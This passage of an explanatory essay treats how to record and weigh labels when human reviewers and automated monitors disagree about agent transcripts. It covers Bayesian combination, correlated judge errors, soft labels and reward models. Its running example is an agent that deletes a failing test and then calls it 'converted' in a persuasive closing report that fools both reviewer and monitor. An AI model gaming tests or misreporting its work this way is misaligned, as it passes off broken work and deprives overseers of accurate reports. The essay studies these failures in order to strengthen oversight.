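Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the model shares with people. In a simulation where reviewers who erred tended to choose the same wrong answer, models that were better than the reviewers still passed 91% of the time. But the simulated reviewers made their mistakes on different items, so most of the panel was usually right, and the test fails when everyone misreads the same item.

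Omar and colleagues could check the test against known answers on one real dataset, a set of simple photographs that people labelled correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but people are rarely wrong about whether a photograph shows a cat or a lorry, so the result doesn't show how well the test works on tasks where reviewers often miss the same flaw.

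Calderon and colleagues treat whether a model outperforms people as a separate question. To answer it, a team needs gold labels from another source, such as the official answers to an exam, and should set ε to 0.

### Evidence that doesn't pass through the reviewers

To overrule reviewers, a team needs evidence that does not depend on any of the reviewers being right. The table ranks four kinds of evidence by how directly they bear on the disputed item and how little further judgement they require.

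| Evidence | What it can settle | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Whether this program or command does what it should on a particular input | The tests check the wrong thing, or the agent has changed them |
| Proof | Whether this formal statement is true in every case | The formal statement isn't the claim people cared about |
| Later outcomes | What happened after this item went into use | Something else caused the outcome, or nobody noticed the harm |
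| Planted items | How often a reviewer or monitor is right on items like these | The real items are subtler or look different |

Running the program is the strongest evidence because it tests the code directly, so a crash on ordinary input outweighs any reviewer's "correct" label. A successful run is weaker evidence, since it covers only the inputs somebody tried. A worse problem is that the agent may have deleted a failing test. The remaining tests would then all pass, and a team that relied on them would confirm the mistaken label. Tests are therefore independent evidence only if the agent can't alter them.

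A machine-checked proof covers every case, but it ranks below execution as evidence because few claims about an agent's conduct have a formal statement, and people still have to check the statement when there is one.

Later outcomes also provide evidence about the disputed item, but they take time to appear, and subtle harm may never be noticed. They can make a correct label look wrong. For example, a program that a reviewer correctly approved may crash a month later because another engineer changed the code around it.

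Planted items rank last because they show only how often the monitor and the reviewer are right in general. The team still has to infer who is probably right about the disputed item, and that inference can fail. If the same model wrote all the synthetic attacks, for instance, a monitor might learn to recognise that model's style and catch nearly all of them while missing real misconduct.

A monitor can often avoid relying on its track record by pointing to evidence that people can check. If it quotes the line in the log where the agent deletes the test, anyone can open the log and check, including the reviewer who missed the deletion. NYU's notes on Chang give a similar example, in which Chang looks through scratched glasses and sees the scratches on them. Reviewers can likewise recognise their own mistakes with the same imperfect judgement that produced them, if someone shows them where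 to look.

### Combining conflicting signals

Sometimes there is nothing to run or look up, and the team has only a reviewer's label, a monitor's verdict and an estimate of how accurate each one is. Bayes' rule shows how to combine them:

odds of harm after the signals = odds of harm before × (chance of these signals if harmful / chance of these signals if harmless).

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If the reviewer and the monitor make independent errors, the fraction on the right splits into one multiplier for each of them. A flag multiplies the odds by

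sensitivity / (1 − specificity),

and the absence of a flag multiplies them by

(1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

One transcript in ten is harmful, so the odds that a transcript is harmful start at 1 to 9, or 0.111. The reviewer from the earlier example has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, so a flag multiplies those odds by 0.70 / 0.05 = 14, and no flag multiplies them by 0.30 / 0.95 = 0.316. The monitor has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, so its multipliers are 47.5 for a flag and 0.051 for no flag.

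| Who flagged the transcript | Odds of harm | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.111 × 14 × 47.5 = 73.9 | 98.7% |
| Only the monitor | 0.111 × 0.316 × 47.5 = 1.67 | 62.5% |
| Only the reviewer | 0.111 × 14 × 0.051 = 0.079 | 7.4% |
| Neither | 0.111 × 0.316 × 0.051 = 0.0018 | 0.2% |

If the monitor flags a transcript that the reviewer labeled harmless, the label is more likely wrong than right, so the team has grounds to overrule it. If only the reviewer flags a transcript, the chance of harm is about 7%, slightly below the 10% for a transcript that neither has checked, because the missing monitor flag lowers the chance more than the reviewer's flag raises it.

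These conclusions depend heavily on how common harm is. When only the monitor flags a transcript, the two multipliers together raise the odds of harm 15-fold. If one transcript in 100 is harmful instead of one in ten, the odds become 15 to 99, or a 13% chance of harm, so the reviewer is probably right. For harm to be more likely than not after such a disagreement, more than one transcript in 16 must be harmful to begin with. A team that measured its monitor on a test set full of attacks and then used it on ordinary traffic would overrule far too many correct labels if it kept the test set's starting odds.

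### Acting on an unlikely harm

Deciding what is probably true doesn't settle what to do. Suppose an agent asks permission for an action, and the reviewer flags it but the monitor doesn't. The action is about 93% likely to be harmless. Stopping a harmless action has some cost, and allowing a harmful one usually costs more. Stopping it is the cheaper choice on average when

chance of harm > cost of a false stop / (cost of a false stop + cost of a missed harm).

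If a false stop wastes $100 of an engineer's time and a missed harm costs $5,000 to repair, the team should stop an action when its probability of harm exceeds 100 / 5,100, or about 2%. Here the probability is 7.4%, so the expected cost is about $370 (7.4% of $5,000) if the team allows the action and about $93 (92.6% of $100) if it stops the action. The team should therefore stop it, even though the reviewer's label is probably wrong. With these accuracies, a lone flag from the reviewer justifies a stop whenever a missed harm costs more than about 13 times as much as a false stop.

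The team should still record the two decisions separately. It has good reason to stop the action, but it would be a mistake to store the item as "harmful" and train a monitor on it, because more than nine in ten items like this are harmless.

The team can often pay for better evidence instead. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, compare the expected cost of accepting a label with the cost of sending it for a final judgement or leaving it unresolved. When only the monitor flagged a transcript, accepting "harmful" has a 37.5% chance of error. Suppose an expert who is right 95% of the time charges $10 to review the transcript. On average, accepting the label costs 0.375 times the cost of an error, while asking the expert costs $10 plus 0.05 times that cost. The expert is worth paying once an error costs more than about $31. The team might reasonably accept the monitor's label for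 one transcript among thousands in a training set, but it should ask the expert if it will use the label to decide whether to shut an agent down.

### When the errors aren't independent

These calculations assumed that the reviewer and the monitor make independent errors. But the persuasive closing reports fooled both of them on 25 of the 30 harmful transcripts the reviewer missed. The monitor then catches only the other five, but it still raises about 17 false alarms that the reviewer doesn't. When only the monitor flags a transcript, the chance of harm is therefore about 5 in 22, or 23%.

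Measuring the monitor again wouldn't fix this. Its true sensitivity in that case is 71.5%, but putting that figure into the formula would still give a 56% chance of harm. The team would overrule the reviewer and be wrong three times out of four. The formula also underestimates the risk in transcripts that neither the monitor nor the reviewer flagged. Nearly 3% of those are harmful, compared with 0.2% when the errors were independent.

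Adding more automated judges seems like an obvious remedy, but they tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that found substantial correlations between the errors of language models, and a 2026 paper by Kohli with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By a standard formula, nine equally good judges are worth

9 / (1 + 8 × correlation)

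independent ones, so an average correlation of about 0.44 between their errors would be enough to reduce nine votes to two.

Even a little overlap between monitors makes a second flag weaker evidence of harm. Suppose one monitor flags a transcript that the reviewer passed, which gives a 62.5% chance of harm, and a second, equally accurate monitor also flags it. The table shows the new chance of harm if the second monitor repeats the first one's verdict on some share of transcripts and judges the rest independently.

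| Share of verdicts repeated | Multiplier for the second flag | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 98.8% |
| 10% | 8.1 | 93.1% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 76.1% |
| All | 1 | 62.5% |

If the second monitor copies just one in ten of the first monitor's verdicts, its flag loses most of its value as evidence. When the first monitor raises a false alarm, the second would rarely make the same mistake by chance, so even occasional copying is the most likely reason for both to wrongly flag the same transcript.

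### Shared bias and repeated checks

Yang and colleagues built JABER, a method for checking labels one step at a time, around this problem. The program keeps track of two unknowns together, whether the current label is correct and whether some shared bias is affecting the judges. The bias might be a preference for longer answers or for answers from a related model. The chance that a judge supports the current label follows the S-shaped curve used for reward models, applied to

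±w + d.

Here w is how well the judge can tell right from wrong, and d is the effect of the bias towards the current label. The sign on w is plus if the label is correct and minus if it isn't.

Suppose w is 1. If the label is correct and there is no bias, each check supports it 73% of the time. The rate is the same if the label is wrong and there is a bias with d = 2, because the sum is −1 + 2 = 1, so these checks can't distinguish the two cases however many we run.

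If a program ignored the bias and started with even odds that the label was correct, ten typical checks would still raise that probability to about 99%. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever d is greater than w, such a program eventually becomes certain of a wrong label. Suppose instead that a program allows for the bias, starting with a 50% chance that the label is correct and a 30% chance that the bias is present. Endless checks of this kind would then raise the probability that the label is correct only to 70%.

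Real judgements can be just as uninformative. Yang and colleagues examined the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of paired answers for testing automated judges. Later judgements supported the initial choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong. By Bayes' rule, that support multiplies the odds that the initial choice was right by only 1.004.

Automated judges did better on LLMJudge, a dataset about whether documents are relevant to a search. Their support for initial labels was 17 percentage points higher when the labels were correct than when they were incorrect, so they could help to find mistakes. But a judge that can help to find mistakes may not be good enough to correct them. The replacement labels were wrong more often than the initial ones. Yang and colleagues also tried switching labels selectively, based on the pattern of earlier judgements.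 This lowered the error rate by only 0.7 points compared with a simple majority vote, with a 95% interval from a 1.1-point increase to a 2.4-point reduction.

New information can help when more opinions don't. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues used claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and gave some of the judges a background account that could be misleading. One claim was that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. It was published that day, so the initial label, "refuted", was correct, but the background account gave the date as 22 September. A first judge read the account and rejected the correct label, and a second replaced it with "supported". JABER put the chance that the new label was correct at 76%, but its estimate of the chance that the account was influencing the judges had also risen. It sent the claim to a third model, which hadn't seen the account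 and looked up the evidence. That model restored the original label.

JABER made no errors on the 40 test claims. A version that ignored shared bias made one error, and a cheap model that relabeled every claim made three. With so few claims, these differences could be due to chance. Several simpler strategies also made no errors, including one that relabeled every claim and used the third model only when the new label differed from the old one. These strategies all had access to a model that had not read the misleading account.

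The quality of the new information also matters. On a set of health questions, replacement labels were right 92.5% of the time when the judge received a passage researchers had chosen because it supported the correct answer. When the judge received two conflicting passages, accuracy fell to 80%. A real team doesn't know the correct answer in advance, so it can't choose passages this way and should expect accuracy closer to 80%.

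For the transcript with the deleted test, the list of changed files would be new evidence because the agent's wording can't affect it. A second monitor reading the agent's closing report could be misled by the same wording as the first, just as another judge could be misled by the false account of *The Hobbit*.

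## How should a pipeline record its confidence in each label?

Suppose five reviewers read a transcript and three mark it "harmless". A pipeline that keeps only the majority label stores "harmless", just as it would if all five had agreed. But the chance that the transcript is harmful is very different in the two cases. The table shows these chances, calculated with Bayes' rule, assuming that one transcript in ten is harmful and that each reviewer has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, like the one in the earlier example.

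| Votes for "harmless" and "harmful" | Stored label | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | harmless | 0.03% |
| 4 to 1 | harmless | 1.5% |
| 3 to 2 | harmless | 41% |

These figures assume that voters make errors independently. If they share a mistake, the unanimous vote is much weaker evidence that the label is correct. Even so, anyone who trains on these labels, or can recheck only a few, needs to know which ones came from a 3–2 vote.

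A combined label can be one that most reviewers didn't choose. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, discusses a dataset of Reddit comments labelled by emotion. Five people labelled the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Two of them included "approval", and no other emotion got more than one vote. The dataset kept any emotion with at least two votes, so it recorded only "approval". A model trained on this dataset matched the stored labels better than 87% of the reviewers did. Kucharski argues that such a model has at best learned the rule for combining votes, not how to understand emotion.

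### Soft labels

A soft label is a probability instead of a single category. In the last section's example, the chance of harm was 62.5% when only the monitor flagged a transcript, so the soft label for that transcript is 0.625. A hard label would round this up to 1.

Developers can train a model on either kind of label with the same formula, called cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)].

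Here p is the label and q is the model's predicted probability of harm. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

| Model's prediction (q) | Loss if the label is 0.625 | Loss if the label is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.625 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.73 | 0.01 |

If the label is 1, the loss keeps falling as the model's prediction approaches 1. If the label is 0.625, the loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.625 and more than twice as high at 0.99.

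*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label on sentence pairs, polite and impolite requests, and ambiguous photographs. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and made no clear difference to it on the other two. On all three, they narrowed the gap between the models' probabilities and the spread of people's votes. The paper reports an average reduction of 32% in this gap, but the results in its table give reductions of 32%, 13% and 16%, which average 20%.

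Some of the benefit credited to soft labels may come from fixing wrong labels, because collecting more votes can change which answer is most common. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They had 480 people relabel images of digits, then trained some models on the new soft labels and others on the majority answer from the same votes. On handwritten digits that people disagreed about, soft labels improved accuracy by one to four percentage points. They found more value in better calibration on difficult images and more consistent results between training runs.

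Soft labels may also help a model find things that most reviewers overlook. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), the task was to spot arguments that leave a step unstated. Majority votes often recorded the least explicit ones as "none". A model trained on soft labels found 71% of them and one trained on majority labels found 61%, though their training objectives also differed.

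### What more votes would settle

A soft label of 0.4 might mean that 2 of 5 reviewers voted "harmful", or that 40 of 100 did. A few more votes could easily change the first estimate but would hardly move the second, because with 100 votes the team already knows that people are divided. Researchers use "epistemic" for the uncertainty that more labels would remove and "aleatoric" for the disagreement that would remain.

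Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two by treating an automated judge's prediction as if it were worth a certain number of votes:

estimate = (trust × judge's prediction + votes for "harmful") / (trust + number of votes).

Suppose the judge predicts that 40% of reviewers would vote "harmful", and its prediction counts as five votes. The estimate is (5 × 0.4 + 2) / (5 + 5) = 40% when 2 of 5 reviewers voted "harmful", and (5 × 0.4 + 40) / (5 + 100) = 40% when 40 of 100 did. Lail measures the uncertainty about the next vote with entropy, which is 0 when the vote is certain and highest, at 0.693, when both outcomes are equally likely.

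| | 2 of 5 voted "harmful" | 40 of 100 voted "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of reviewers | 40% | 40% |
| Total uncertainty | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Part that more votes would remove | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| Part that would remain | 0.626 | 0.668 |

The total uncertainty is the same in both cases, but more votes would remove ten times as much of it in the first. A pipeline that stores only 0.4 can't distinguish the two cases, so it needs to store a second number for the amount of evidence.

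Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs that each had 100 labels, revealing between 0 and 10 of them at the start. Each method then chose a tenth of the pairs for more labelling. Choosing by the removable part of the uncertainty reduced the error by 15.0 units, while choosing by total uncertainty reduced it by 8.2. But choosing the pairs with the fewest revealed labels reduced it by 14.3. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with every pair, so the more elaborate method had little chance to do better. For now, a team can get most of the benefit by storing the number of votes behind each label.

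Even these two numbers describe how people would vote, which may differ from the probability that the label is true. In the 4–1 vote in the first table, 20% of the reviewers voted "harmful", but the probability of harm was only 1.5%. A pipeline should therefore store the votes and the estimated probability separately.

### A record for one transcript

The table shows an invented record for the transcript with the deleted test. The last column gives a reason for each field, mostly from findings in earlier sections.

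| Field | Entry | Reason for storing it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question | "Does the closing report misstate what the agent did?" (instructions, version 3) | Reviewers settled most of their disputes about legal requirements once they had the missing conditions |
| Original votes | Reviewer 17: no. Monitor: yes | A majority label hides the difference between 5–0 and 3–2 |
| Expertise and measured accuracy | Software engineer; flagged 14 of 20 planted harmful transcripts and 1 of 20 harmless ones | Highly qualified people did little better than chance on science questions outside their field |
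| Time spent | 2 minutes | Programmers who fixed a hidden defect spent almost twice as long on the task as those who didn't |
| Position in session | 63rd transcript | People caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session |
| Saw a model's verdict first? | No | Suggested labels pull reviewers towards the model's answer |
| Kind of evidence | Read the closing report but not the list of changed files | A persuasive report can mislead everyone who relies on it |
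| Adjudication and reasons | Second engineer: yes. The log shows a deleted test that the report lists as "converted" | A quoted line lets other people check the decision |
| Estimated probability | 62.5% before adjudication, 97% after | The right action depends on how likely harm is |
| Recheck | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the instructions change | A later audit found flaws in at least one in six tasks that a careful screening had approved |

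The final probability includes the answer of the expert from the last section, who is right 95% of the time. If the expert's errors are independent of the others', a "yes" from the expert multiplies the odds of harm by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, from 1.67 to 31.7, or a 97% chance. The quoted line in the log probably justifies more confidence than that.

The team should keep the individual entries even after calculating a probability. If it later learns that reviewers miss more after their 50th transcript, it can correct every affected estimate without relabeling the transcripts.

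The pipeline also needs to record who cast which vote. A public dataset of skin photographs includes diagnoses and confidence ratings from up to three dermatologists per case. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared each dermatologist with the other two, which required reconstructing the three separate lists of diagnoses from the public data. The study could use only 78 of 318 otherwise suitable cases, and those 78 had more possible diagnoses and lower confidence than the rest.

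Written reasons can help improve the instructions as well as individual labels. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts had to give a label and a reason for items on which several models disagreed, without seeing the models' answers. A model then used the labels and reasons to rewrite the instructions.

### Checking stated confidence

The record has no field for how sure the reviewer felt. That information can be useful, but only after the team has compared it with results on items with known answers.

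In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, dermatologists rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing would score 50%.

| Dermatologists' confidence | Dermatologists' accuracy | Algorithm's accuracy on the same cases |
|---|---|---|
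| 1 | 50.8% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 76.1% |
| 3 | 66.2% | 76.7% |
| 4 | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| 5 | 89.9% | 82.0% |

The ratings were informative and showed when the algorithm's opinion was most useful. But nobody could have known in advance that a 3 meant 66%. Different people may also use the same scale differently. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites research in which confidence ratings made combined labels more accurate. It also notes that very skilled people tend to underestimate themselves relative to their peers. A rating of 3 from an expert may therefore deserve more weight than a 5 from a beginner.

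Pavlovic and colleagues had reviewers answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit. They avoided numerical confidence ratings because people are often poorly calibrated when they give them.

A model's stated confidence can be higher when its predictions are worse. Lail had GPT-5.6 predict the results of rolling three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the die, and 15 when the description was so informative that its predictions were almost perfect. A team that sent the low-confidence predictions to experts would have sent many of the best ones.

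A team can check a reviewer by asking how confident they are in each label and looking at how they labeled the planted items.

| Stated confidence | Items | Correct | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 4 (67%) | 4 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² = 1.66 |
| 60% | 4 | 2 (50%) | 2 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² = 1.04 |

Calibration compares the first column with the third. This reviewer seems overconfident, since they were right 67% of the time when they claimed 90% confidence. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the result, counting a correct label as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Here it is 2.70 / 10 = 0.27. Lower is better, and saying "50%" every time would score 0.25, so taking this reviewer's confidence literally is slightly worse than ignoring it.

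Ten items are enough to show the calculation but not to judge the reviewer. Someone who is right 90% of the time would still get four or fewer out of six right about 11% of the time. To measure the reviewer's accuracy at 90% confidence to within five percentage points, a team would need around 140 items that have known answers and that the reviewer labeled with that confidence. Good calibration also isn't enough to identify wrong labels, because a reviewer who is right 60% of the time and always says "60%" is perfectly calibrated but gives every label the same score.

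### Testing a model against an uncertain answer

A team testing a model can use the recorded uncertainty instead of choosing one answer for each item. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, did this for models that identify 419 skin conditions from photographs. Several dermatologists had ranked the likely conditions in each case. Earlier researchers combined the rankings by giving a condition 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and so on, then treated the condition with the most points as the truth.

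Stutz and colleagues instead generated many sets of probabilities that fit the rankings, scored each model against the top condition in every set, and averaged the scores. In one case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The points system narrowly ranks hemangioma first. Two models each listed three possible conditions, and both included hemangioma, so both would get full marks under that system. But only one model also listed melanoma. Under one of the new scoring methods, that model scored 100% and the other model scored 70%.

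At least a quarter of all cases had significant uncertainty about the top condition. Choosing a different plausible answer could change a model's overall accuracy by up to four percentage points, and the single-answer method usually overestimated accuracy.

The new scores depend on how much the team trusts its dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues didn't know the right level of trust, so they reported results for a range of levels. Recording each reviewer's measured accuracy would narrow that range. It wouldn't reveal a mistake that all the dermatologists shared, because the method can only assign probability to conditions that at least one of them suggested.

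Combining votes into one label can also overstate how often a model's output includes the right answer. Some medical models give a list of possible diagnoses, long enough to include the right one a chosen share of the time. In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Stutz et al. (2023) used majority labels to set the length of such lists, aiming for 72%. When they checked the lists against the experts' individual diagnoses, the share fell short of that target by 10% on average.

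A team should also report scores separately for clear and unclear items. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. A low score on those items is therefore weak evidence of how able either the expert or the model is.

### Reward models that predict disagreement

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, so it can represent disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. If reviewers split 60–40, the best fit is a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, as if the answers were almost equally good. But the same split could occur when one answer is bland and the other is one that some people love and others hate. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that single-score reward models gave similar rewards whether people agreed or were divided, while models that predict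 a range of scores could identify divisive answers.

One way to predict a range is to give each answer an average score, r, and a spread, s. The share of people who prefer A is then

Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that preferences alone can't determine these numbers. If the averages differ by 1 and the spreads are 3 and 4, the formula gives Φ(1/5) = 58%. Doubling all the scores and spreads gives 58% again.

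Fang and colleagues' solution is to also ask whether each answer clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of people say that an answer clears the low bar, while 50% say it clears the high one. Only an average of 1 and a spread of 1 fit both percentages.

They used models to answer the extra questions. On one dataset, an ordinary reward model trained on soft labels scored 71.7% on a standard test. A version of their method raised that to 80.4%, but it scored slightly lower on a second test (58.2% against 59.3%). The ordinary model scored 75.9% on the first test when trained on majority labels instead, so soft labels don't always improve accuracy.

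*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that produces 32 possible scores for each answer. The distribution of scores can take any shape, including separate clusters. This is useful because people's ratings often form clusters. In one dataset where people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, 28% of the replies had separate groups of high and low ratings.

The range of scores was most useful when the model could decline to judge. When Wang and colleagues removed the 30% of comparisons where the model was least certain, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% for helpfulness and from 74.0% to 78.5% for harmlessness. When the model had to choose every time, penalising answers with widely spread scores improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Most of the value of an uncertainty estimate therefore seems to depend on having another way to judge the hard cases.

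Training a judge to give probabilities may not require several votes per item. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, rewarded an automated judge with

1 − (stated probability − vote)²,

where the vote is 1 or 0. If 60% of people prefer answer B, a judge that states 0.6 earns 0.76 on average, while one that states 1 earns 0.60. So even single votes reward an honest probability, as long as there are enough of them. Li and colleagues compared 50,000 pairs of answers with one vote each to 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. The first set produced the better judge, which matched the majority on 87% of test pairs, compared with 83%. However, the two judges had different training methods, and all the votes came from a model playing different characters. Real people's votes may be less predictable.

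### Grading evidence in medicine and intelligence

Many medical guideline writers use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. The writers then lower the rating for problems such as bias or inconsistent results, and may raise it for strengths such as a very large effect. They rate the strength of a recommendation separately, because a treatment may be worth recommending on weak evidence if the patient would otherwise probably die.

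A pipeline could grade labels in a similar way. A label might start at high if a program's crash supports it, and at low if it rests on only one reviewer's opinion. The pipeline could lower the reviewer's label further if the reviewer saw a model's verdict first.

US intelligence agencies separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the evidence. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees these agencies, assigns probability ranges to words, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 80–95% for "very likely". Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. They should also explain what causes their uncertainty, what would change their view, and how a new judgement differs from an earlier one.

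Before adjudication, the record for the deleted test could read: "The transcript is likely harmful. We have low confidence in this estimate because the reviewer didn't check the changed files." The second sentence explains why the estimate might change and what to check next.

A paper written in 2019 at the intelligence agencies' own university (NIU, 2024) reports that the standards never defined the confidence levels, so agencies used different criteria and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. It also argues that likelihood and confidence aren't fully separate, since it makes no sense to be almost certain of an invasion but have low confidence in that judgement. A pipeline can avoid some of this confusion by using facts in the record to define each level, such as the number of independent votes and whether anybody checked the log.

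### What a fuller record costs

The most obvious cost is extra reviewers. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that datasets with several votes per item are scarce and usually more expensive, though they saw benefits with fewer than seven votes per item. A team can save money by varying the number of votes per item. Collecting five votes on each of 1,000 transcripts would take 5,000 labels. If the team instead starts with two votes and adds three more only when the first two differ, it needs 2,600 labels, assuming they differ on 20% of transcripts. Adding three votes to a random 5% of the transcripts where the first two agreed, to look for shared mistakes, brings the total to 2,720.

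*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests using a model to predict which items need more reviewers. But the model's predictions were only moderately correlated with people's actual disagreement, and they often underestimated it on the most divisive items. A team that relied only on these predictions would assign too few reviewers to some of the items that needed them most.

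Reviewers also lose some privacy. If a manager used the recorded times to set pay, people might leave transcripts open to appear careful, which would make the times meaningless. The people who train models need a reviewer's measured accuracy but not their name, so the team can store names separately and restrict who sees them. This offers less protection in a team of three, where colleagues may easily guess whose records they are reading.

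The estimate of 62.5% is more precise than the evidence supports. It assumes that the reviewer's sensitivity is exactly 70%, but a result of 14 out of 20 is consistent with anything from about 46% to 88%. As sensitivity rises across that range, the chance of harm falls from 75% to 40%. The record should therefore include the 40% to 75% range, or at least round the estimate to "about 60%".

The record is also useless if nobody acts on it. If a pipeline had Anthropic's 100,000 flags and 50 human reviews a week, and marked 1% of the flagged transcripts as low-confidence, reviewing one week's 1,000 low-confidence transcripts would take 20 weeks. Each low-confidence label therefore needs a deadline and a default action if nobody reviews it in time.

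### From the record to the next step

The right next step depends on the probability, the amount of evidence and the kind of question.

| What the record shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| A probability near 0 or 1, with strong evidence | Train on the label and use it in tests |
| An uncertain fact that nobody has checked carefully | Escalate it if the answer matters, and otherwise give it less weight |
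| A stable disagreement about values or taste | Train on the spread of votes |
| Too little information to answer the question | Exclude the item, and keep a count of exclusions |

Giving a label less weight is different from making it softer. A soft label of 0.625 trains a model to predict 0.625. The developer doesn't want that prediction if the log clearly shows that the agent deleted a test and the uncertainty came from a reviewer who never opened the log. Under the soft label, a model that correctly predicted 0.97 would have a loss of 1.33, twice that of a model that predicted 0.625. Multiplying the loss by a small weight, such as 0.1, reduces the doubtful label's effect on training until somebody checks it.

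A team can decide what to escalate by setting a limit on uncertainty and sending everything above it to experts. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes a method by Candès and colleagues that uses a small number of expert labels to choose the limit. The method can guarantee, for example, a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the finished labels are wrong. The guarantee assumes that the experts are right. It also covers only the average error across all labels, so if harmful transcripts are rare, every one of them could be mislabeled.

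Automated labellers should be able to abstain too. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) combined many simple labelling rules and let each one skip low-confidence items. This improved the labels and the model trained on them in every dataset, and every item still got a label because other rules labelled the items that one rule skipped.

Excluding disputed items is sometimes the honest choice. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six specialists classified skin samples, and the researchers stored their votes as a score, so four votes out of six became 0.667. The researchers left three-to-three ties out of some accuracy figures because the true answer was unclear. But a team that drops every disputed transcript from a test may also drop most of the subtle misconduct, so it should report how many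 transcripts it removed and how the monitor classified them.
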